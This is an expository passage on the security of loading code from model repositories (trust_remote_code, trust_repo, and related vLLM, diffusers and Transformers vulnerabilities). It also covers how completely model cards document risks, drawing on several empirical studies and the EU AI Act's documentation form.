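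A library can deal with this by refusing to run on versions with known flaws. MLflow has a setting that forbids models from running their own code. When it is on, MLflow won't load a model in PyTorch's newer export format unless PyTorch 2.10 or later is installed, because the restricted loader in older versions has known vulnerabilities. The operator has to turn this protection on, because MLflow still lets models run code by default for compatibility with existing ones.

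## Permission to run code from a model repository

Some publishers upload Python code alongside a model's weights because the Transformers library can't build the model without it. Anyone who loads the model with that code runs the publisher's program on their own computer, even if the weights are in the safetensors format. Transformers doesn't run the code by default. How much this protects people depends on how often they have to override the default and who tells them to.

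### How the two settings work

Loading a model requires code that builds a working network from its configuration and weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the configuration lists attributes such as the number of layers, while a modelling file defines the layers and their calculations. Transformers includes modelling files for established architectures, so most repositories supply only the configuration and weights.

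If a library has no code for a new model design, such as a different way of encoding word order, the publisher can't describe that design in a configuration file. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that without the publisher's code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand.

In Transformers, the `trust_remote_code` argument controls whether the library runs code from a model repository. It is off by default. If the user sets it to True, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same access to the computer as the user's own program, so the code can do things unrelated to the model.

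In PyTorch Hub, an older and much smaller collection, a publisher adds a file called `hubconf.py` to a GitHub repository, and PyTorch downloads the repository and runs that file. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement* added the `trust_repo` argument because the library had treated any repository a user named as trusted.

According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), setting `trust_repo` to True runs the repository's code and adds the repository to a saved list of trusted ones. Setting it to False prompts the user for confirmation rather than blocking the code, and "check" prompts only if the repository isn't on the list. The list records repositories rather than versions, so one approval also covers any code the owner publishes there later.

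PyTorch now defaults to "check", but for a long time it only displayed a warning and then ran the code. According to PyTorch's older documentation, the stricter default would arrive in version 2.0, but it arrived eleven releases later, in 2.11. The new default requires someone to answer a prompt, so a developer whose program runs unattended on a server will presumably set the argument to True.

The stricter default does not cover PyTorch Hub's function for downloading weights from a web address, which still leaves the restricted pickle loader off unless the caller turns it on.

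### How many models carry code

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five platforms and compared the platforms' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Automated scans | Banners and file labels |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | None documented | None documented |
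| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | None documented | After download only |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Review by maintainers | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | None documented | Prompts through `trust_repo` |

Fewer than one in fifty repositories on Hugging Face contain code. Users may encounter the setting more often than that, because the study counted repositories rather than downloads, and a popular new model is more likely than an old one to need its own code. The count is also approximate because the researchers included any repository with a "custom code" tag or with Python files that had certain names, and some of those models may load without the files.

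The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code grew from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the April peak to many people publishing modified versions of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both released that month. Llama 4 came out on 5 April and could have contributed, but Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, so it could have affected only the last two days of the month. The researchers relied on the release dates and did not check which models the new repositories were based on.

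OpenCSG's figures are even harder to interpret because it gained 3,863 of its 6,165 repositories in August 2024, soon after it added a feature for copying repositories from other sites. Adding the platforms' totals together would therefore count some models twice.

The table's entry for PyTorch Hub also needs a qualification. In October 2025, PyTorch Hub still warned users and continued by default, so they saw a prompt only if they had requested one.

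### What the code contains

The researchers used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for security problems. They first discarded scripts that would never run when a model is loaded, which cut the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009. They then checked the remaining files with three analysers.

On Hugging Face, the tool Bandit flagged 2,824 repositories, or 7.7% of those with custom code. But 78% of its findings were assert statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. Bandit reports these statements because Python can be set to skip them. Siddiq and colleagues call them low-severity "code smells", signs of careless programming that usually aren't vulnerabilities.

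Another 11% of Bandit's findings were supposed hard-coded passwords. At least some of these are probably mistakes, because Bandit treats a variable with "token" in its name as a possible password, and in a language model's code a token is usually a piece of text. Another analyser, CodeQL, flagged 5.2% of the repositories, and 98% of its alerts concerned the way programs compare secrets. The double meaning of "token" may explain these results too.

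The third tool, Semgrep, flagged only 4.6% of the repositories, but its findings are more worrying. About two-thirds of the findings it classified by type of weakness involved unsafe loading of data, mostly through pickle. A user who has carefully chosen a safetensors model could therefore still end up loading a pickle file through the repository's own code. Semgrep also found 494 uses of a Python function that runs text as code.

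None of this shows how many repositories are malicious. The researchers also searched for known malware patterns and found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Most of the others they list came from rules that look for signs of virtual machines. The paper's results section says that these aren't confirmed malware, although its conclusion calls them "malicious code". Hugging Face's scanners also found nothing in the relevant files, but this offers little reassurance because they mainly inspect model files rather than Python source code.

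### What developers misunderstand

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the two settings. Some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model, or assumed it worked the same way for every architecture. Many could not tell which files would run, or whether anything isolated them from the rest of the computer.

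A developer who thinks the setting concerns metadata has no reason to read the code before turning it on. However, the study can't show how common this belief is. About 85% of the discussions were GitHub issues and pull requests, and the researchers kept only those with the setting's name in the title. Developers who understood the setting, or who copied it without thinking about it, had little reason to open one. The two people who selected the discussions also agreed only moderately on which were relevant (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50).

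Many of the complaints concerned practical problems that had little to do with security. Software often failed to pass the setting to the component that needed it, so a model that loaded in one program failed in another. Some hosting services would not run repository code at all, and some public leaderboards prohibited it. Developers asked for clearer error messages and better documentation. They also asked maintainers to add the models to the official libraries so that nobody would need the setting.

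### Who tells users to turn it on

Often the library itself prompts users to grant this permission. In *HF auto train dataset load_metric error*, a user's training run failed while Hugging Face's datasets library was loading the SQuAD metric, a script for scoring answers to reading-comprehension questions. The library had its own `trust_remote_code` setting at the time. The error message said to read the code first and then set the option to True "to remove this error". Someone in a hurry would probably see changing the setting as the solution and skip reading the code.

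A new model's page usually includes a few lines of sample code. If the model needs permission to run code from its repository, the sample has to turn that setting on, so users who copy and run the sample grant the permission. Siddiq and colleagues found that such samples on Hugging Face had no warning next to the setting, although the site displayed warnings elsewhere.

In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a user raised this problem with the maintainers of diffusers, worried that people would copy the setting from tutorials. One person, giving a personal opinion, replied that nobody should put copied code into production without understanding it. That is good advice for an engineer with time to spare, but reading a model's code is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to try it, and the people most likely to copy a tutorial are the least able to judge what the code does.

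### Software that gave permission itself

The serving program vLLM leaves repository code off by default, and operators can also refuse it explicitly. For several months, neither safeguard was fully effective. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), a security advisory from March, reports that two of vLLM's own files, one for a Nemotron vision model and one for Kimi K2.5, always loaded part of the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. A malicious repository could run code on the server through either file.

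The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists every version from 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.18.0 as affected. The recommended repair was to replace the hardcoded value with the operator's setting and to show a clear error if a model needs code that the operator hasn't allowed.

vLLM's developers had already fixed two related flaws, one from 2025 in how the program read a model's configuration and one from 2026 that affected start-up. The two fixed values survived because they were in different parts of the program. Whoever wrote them was probably just trying to make the models work. Siddiq and colleagues' developers complained that the setting got lost between layers of software, and writing True into the innermost call is an easy way around that.

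A model repository can include its own code for generating text. Transformers required users to set `trust_remote_code` before it ran such code from the hub, but it ran the same files from a local folder without that permission. Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate* applied the requirement to both. A local folder is often just a copy of a repository that somebody downloaded earlier, so storing code locally doesn't make it trustworthy.

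### When the check did not work

In other cases, the code ran without permission. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several such flaws in the diffusers library. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The library checked for permission when it downloaded a model, not when it loaded the code. It therefore skipped the check for models already on the computer, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026). If the custom code came from a second repository, the library checked the first one instead.

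Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the point where diffusers loads the code. This fixed the problem and is also a better design, because every way of loading the code now has to go through the same check.

Transformers had a similar flaw. A malicious configuration file could make the library download and run code even with `trust_remote_code` set to False, if the optional `kernels` package was installed. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* dates the exposure from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026, when version 5.3.0 fixed it.

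SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* estimates that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times. The number of people at risk was certainly far smaller, because an attack required the victim to have the kernels package and load a malicious model. But victims had no warning, and they could have been attacked even if they followed Hugging Face's advice exactly.

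A milder problem became public in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that the library saved a repository's text-generation code to the user's disk before asking for permission. If the user declined, the code did not run but stayed on the disk, and CERT/CC warned that a later, trusted load might use it. In a reply that CERT/CC later added to the report, Hugging Face confirmed the behaviour, rated it low severity and said version 5.17.0 had fixed it on 9 September.

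These flaws make the default less protective than it looks, but it still stops the simplest attack, in which a stranger uploads harmful Python and waits for someone to load it.

### The case for letting users opt in

Libraries allow repository code mainly because publishers invent architectures faster than library maintainers can add them. An opt-in lets people use a model on the day it comes out. Researchers benefit most, since many of their designs will never be popular enough for anyone to maintain official code. Developers can also use the setting to load code they wrote themselves, as noted in the reply in the diffusers discussion.

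Maintainers also could not realistically review everything. In April 2025, they would have had to check about 163 new Hugging Face repositories a day. OpenMMLab does review every contribution, but it has only 16 repositories.

Requiring users to opt in is a sensible default for a library that serves researchers. However, users must give permission at a bad time, after they have chosen a model and seen it fail to load.

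### Proposed alternatives

Hugging Face recommends pinning a revision, which means naming the exact version of the repository to load. The *Transformers documentation* gives the main branch as the default, so unless users pin a revision, any fresh download can include new code as well as new generation settings. If an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account, for example, users who have pinned an earlier version keep the code they already had.

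Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is malicious, so Hugging Face tells users in its security policy to "always" verify the modelling files as well. The pinned code may also download other things without pinning them. Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face's hub as unsafe for roughly this reason. Still, pinning takes only one extra argument, so it should be routine for any deployed system that needs repository code.

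A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, would protect people who never read the code. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that platforms sandbox custom code by default, and found that none of the five platforms had a comprehensive system for doing so. A hub can isolate code on its own servers, but most users load models on their own machines, so the libraries or the users would have to handle much of the isolation. Isolation also can't make the model's answers trustworthy, because malicious code inside a sandbox could still read customers' questions and alter the replies.

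Many developers asked for model code to be moved into the library, where maintainers can review it once and users no longer need the setting. But the move takes time, and the code then needs years of maintenance, even though the model may soon be forgotten. Someone who copies a two-year-old command may still give permission to run repository code that the library has since replaced.

Datasets on Hugging Face could also come with Python scripts. A staff member explained in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* that Hugging Face had disabled the online preview for such datasets because some people were abusing it. Version 4.0.0 of the datasets library then removed support for scripts entirely, along with `trust_remote_code`, according to Hugging Face's release notes.

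Ending support for dataset scripts broke existing work. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and someone from the dataset's side replied that nobody had had time to convert it yet. The workaround suggested in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* was to install an older version of the library, which restores script support but can leave the user without later security fixes.

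Removing the option to run repository code was probably still right for datasets, because publishers can nearly always convert their data to a standard format such as Parquet, which stores tables and needs no script. A new model architecture can't be converted this way. Until a library includes the code for it, someone has to supply that code, and whoever loads the model has to decide whether to run it.

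## Model card templates

Someone deciding whether to trust a model or the code in its repository will probably look first at the model card, which is the repository's documentation. An empty card never causes an error, and many publishers leave large parts of the template unchanged.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards and was presented at a conference in January 2019. It proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record containing nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations.

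The most distinctive requirement was to break the results down by group, such as age, gender or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The paper's example card, for a smile detector, shows that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The card also warns developers against using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how a face looked.

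Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They therefore recommended other checks too, such as audits by outsiders.

### Hugging Face's template

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* keeps most of these topics and adds others, including environmental impact and sample code. It combines bias, risks and limitations in one section. It defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance between groups, a risk as a social problem the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail.

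The instructions divide the work among three roles. A developer fills in the training details and results, and a project organiser describes the model and its uses. The sections on bias and risk need a "sociotechnic", someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. One person may fill several roles, but few hobbyists have all these skills.

Hugging Face recommends filling in as much of its model card template as possible, but publishers can leave sections out or upload a model with no card, according to the company's *Building a model card*.

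Software can also create the card when a developer uploads a model from Transformers without writing one. The table outlines one such card on Hugging Face that its publisher did not edit. "Placeholder" stands for the words "More Information Needed".

| Part of the card | Default content |
|---|---|
| Description | A note that software generated the card |
| Developer, licence and parent model | Placeholders |
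| Direct and out-of-scope uses | Placeholders |
| Bias, risks and limitations | Placeholder |
| Recommendations | A general sentence about informing users |
| Training data and settings | Placeholders |
| Evaluation data and results | Placeholders |
| Environmental impact | A link to a carbon calculator, then placeholders |

The recommendation is that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations", but the card doesn't list any. A reader can see that the section is empty, but a program that searches cards for words such as "bias" or "limitations" may count it as complete.

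The generated card also omits the annotated template's optional section on whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for violent content or non-consensual intimate imagery. A publisher can therefore fill in every blank on the card without seeing these questions.

The Trainer, the part of Transformers that runs training, generates another kind of card. In Hugging Face's *no_need_to_name_this*, it listed the training settings but left a placeholder under intended uses and limitations, and described the model as trained on "an unknown dataset". The developer presumably knew which dataset it was, but the software had no record of it. The card still contains a hidden comment with instructions for the publisher to proofread and complete the card, then delete the comment.

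### What publishers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first very large study of these cards. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 model repositories, of which 32,111 had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. Training details appeared in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%.

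Popular models had better cards. Among the 100 most downloaded, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. But across the hub, the gap between sections was widening, as the share of cards with training details rose and the shares with limitations and evaluation fell.

More recent studies have used different samples and methods. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) reported on 456,545 models that were ready to use as of June 2024. Excluding placeholder text, 15.9% of the models had documented evaluations, but only 2.2% had documented risks and limitations.

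*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It uses a tool that turns a repository's documentation into a structured inventory, and counts which fields the tool could fill.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covered only models derived from a few well-known ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it collected 3,353 derived models and used keywords to select 2,322 cards. A language model then answered yes-or-no questions about what each card documented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded only 100 cards, by how much detail they gave.

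| Study | Technical details | Evaluation | Limits, risks or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 32,111 cards | Training 74.3% | 15.4% | Limitations 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 456,545 models | – | 15.9% | Risks and limitations 2.2% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas*, 100 cards | Architecture over 90% | Over 90% | Out-of-scope uses about 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 models | Training settings 25.4%, datasets 39.4% | – | Limitations 16.7%, safety risks 9.8% |
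| *Safety Direction Adapter*, 2,322 cards | Method 89.8%, dataset 35.1% | – | Safety 14.0% |

In all the studies, publishers documented how they made a model far more often than what could go wrong with it. The percentages are hard to compare, partly because Liang and colleagues counted only models that had cards. Of all the repositories in their data, about 7.5% had a card with a limitations section, which is still more than three times Chakraborti and colleagues' 2.2%. Placeholder text probably explains part of the difference. The hub also grew enormously between the two studies, mostly through individuals' uploads.

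The high figures in *AI Transparency Atlas* probably reflect its choice of cards. The 14.0% in *Safety Direction Adapter* may also be too high, because the keyword filter had already removed the least informative cards. The question given to the language model covered any safety-related "intent or measures", so a card announcing that someone had removed the model's refusals might have counted.

The evidence on bias and intended use is weaker. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which 18% reported information about bias. Erfan and colleagues found no models with an intended-use field, almost certainly because of the limits of their extraction tool. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Eighteen popular cards can't represent the whole hub,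 but they are enough to show that Erfan and colleagues' figure of zero is wrong.

### Why the risk sections stay empty

Part of the reason is that publishers lack time and skill. According to Liang and colleagues, Hugging Face's user study found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Individuals contributed 87.6% of the models in Chakraborti and colleagues' sample, so most publishers had no ethicist or lawyer to ask.

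*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 developers who had documented generative models on open platforms. Some doubted that anyone read the sections on risk. One had written extensively about ethical considerations and never received feedback. Another said people thought such a section was good but unnecessary.

Developers also tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One tested a model for bias with an established benchmark because the benchmark was simple to run and allowed comparison with other models. The same developer didn't test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because few companies used benchmarks for them. Another considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document and asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", a reluctance that no template can fix.

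Competition may make this worse. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their scores on six benchmarks. After adjusting for factors such as size and popularity, they found that the odds that a model's card documented risks were 53.4% lower for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. This is only an association, and fewer than 70 of the models documented risks at all. But it fits the interviews, since a publisher who wants attention for a high score has little to gain from listing the model's faults.

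### Does a fuller card attract more users?

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards increase downloads, which would give publishers a selfish reason to write them. They chose 42 popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, which took about 40 minutes per card. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

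The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group's did not change significantly.

This is better evidence than the fact that popular models have longer cards, because the researchers changed the cards themselves. But it is still weak, since the paper doesn't describe assigning models to the two groups at random, and in a batch of only 16, a jump in one or two models could greatly affect the average. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed.

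Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a safety document, because a good card should persuade some people not to use the model. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone read the warnings or changed a deployment because of them.

### Better disclosure or empty compliance

Templates seem to work best when software can supply the answers. Liang and colleagues found only 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, and automated training tools had written 542 of them. The Trainer also lists the settings, so the developer doesn't have to remember them. Even when a publisher has written nothing, the hub can display some facts it reads from the files. One model's page on Hugging Face gives its size as 6.74 billion parameters above a card full of placeholders.

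Automation adds technical details to a model card but leaves the risk section unchanged, because software can't determine who might misuse a model or which groups the model treats badly. A card can therefore look fuller without containing any more safety information.

There is some evidence that publishers who complete one part of a card are more likely to complete others. In a sample of 7,092 models with open weights and training data, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high when the publisher had reported an evaluation. Running tests may reveal problems worth reporting, or careful publishers may simply do both. The study can't separate these explanations, but the template encourages publishers to complete both sections.

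A model card section can be filled in and still contain nothing specific to the model. Tang and colleagues give an example of a minimal card, based on a participant's own, whose entire section on limitations and biases is one sentence saying that the system, like all large language models, may show biases related to demographics, professions and culture. This sentence would satisfy most automated checks, but it could describe almost any model. A visible placeholder is more useful to a cautious deployer because it shows that nobody has documented the risks.

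None of these studies compared publishers given a template with publishers given a blank page, so they don't show whether the template increases disclosure. It probably helps people who already intend to write something. For everyone else, a shorter list of specific questions might work better than a long form, because even a "no" to a question like "Have you tested whether this model still refuses harmful requests?" is useful.

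### When someone modifies the model

Many downloads are of modified models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from which. When both the original and the derived model had cards, the original's card was about twice as long on average, a difference of around 5,000 characters.

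About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Both phrases occur in the ready-made cards described above, so the count is a reasonable guide to how many publishers started from one. It is a less reliable guide to how many cards are empty, because a publisher can fill in every section and forget to delete the notice. The phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of added parameters), but not in those of merged models or compressed versions.

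The Hugging Face model card for *gemma pro 3.1b ko v0.1* has placeholders for the licence, the parent model, the developer and the out-of-scope uses. The model's name suggests that it is a Korean version of Google's Gemma. Laufer and colleagues point out that Gemma's licence bans certain uses, such as generating pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. The card mentions none of these terms, so someone who found the model through a search would have to guess the parent from the name and look up the parent's card.

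Licences also sometimes change when one model is derived from another. Laufer and colleagues found that the derived model had a different licence in about 15% of 320,065 cases, usually a more permissive one. Gemma's licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what people use the model for. A deployer who trusts the new label may therefore break the original terms without knowing they exist.

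Laufer and colleagues measured the length of cards, not whether particular warnings survived. A short card that links to the parent's could be adequate, and some of the lost text presumably covers training runs or benchmarks that no longer apply. Converting a model to another file format may also do less damage to its documentation than fine-tuning does. In Erfan and colleagues' study, the highest documentation score was only 68.7 out of 100, and many of the 269 models that received it were GGUF versions of well-known models.

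Copying every warning wouldn't solve the problem either. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did with Llama 2, so a copied statement that the model refuses dangerous requests could be false. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content.

The developers in the interviews often thought that somebody else should document such risks, either the company that trained the original model or whoever deployed it. But the original developer can't test modifications that don't exist yet, and a deployer may not know what the fine-tuner changed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise argues that cards concentrate on how developers built a model and give too little help to those who reuse it. The fine-tuner is best placed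 to link to the parent's card and report a new refusal test, and could do both in a few lines.

### The EU's documentation form

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build the models into their own products. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Companies that sign the code commit to recording the information in the form. Other providers must meet the same legal requirements but can choose their own format.

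The form covers the model's name, release date, architecture, size and licence. It also covers acceptable and intended uses, the training process, data sources, and the computing power and energy used in training. Each item is marked for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies, and the authorities receive theirs only on request. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it, so a completed form, unlike a model card, can remain private.

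Open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and share them freely and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and use. An open-weight model may not qualify, for example because its licence forbids commercial use. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

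Chakraborti and colleagues note that the Act endorses model cards for open-source AI but largely exempts it from strict reporting standards. The exemption is reasonable for volunteers, but it means the form does little to improve the emptiest cards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most people who publish derived models have no duty to complete the form and can leave Hugging Face's template unchanged.
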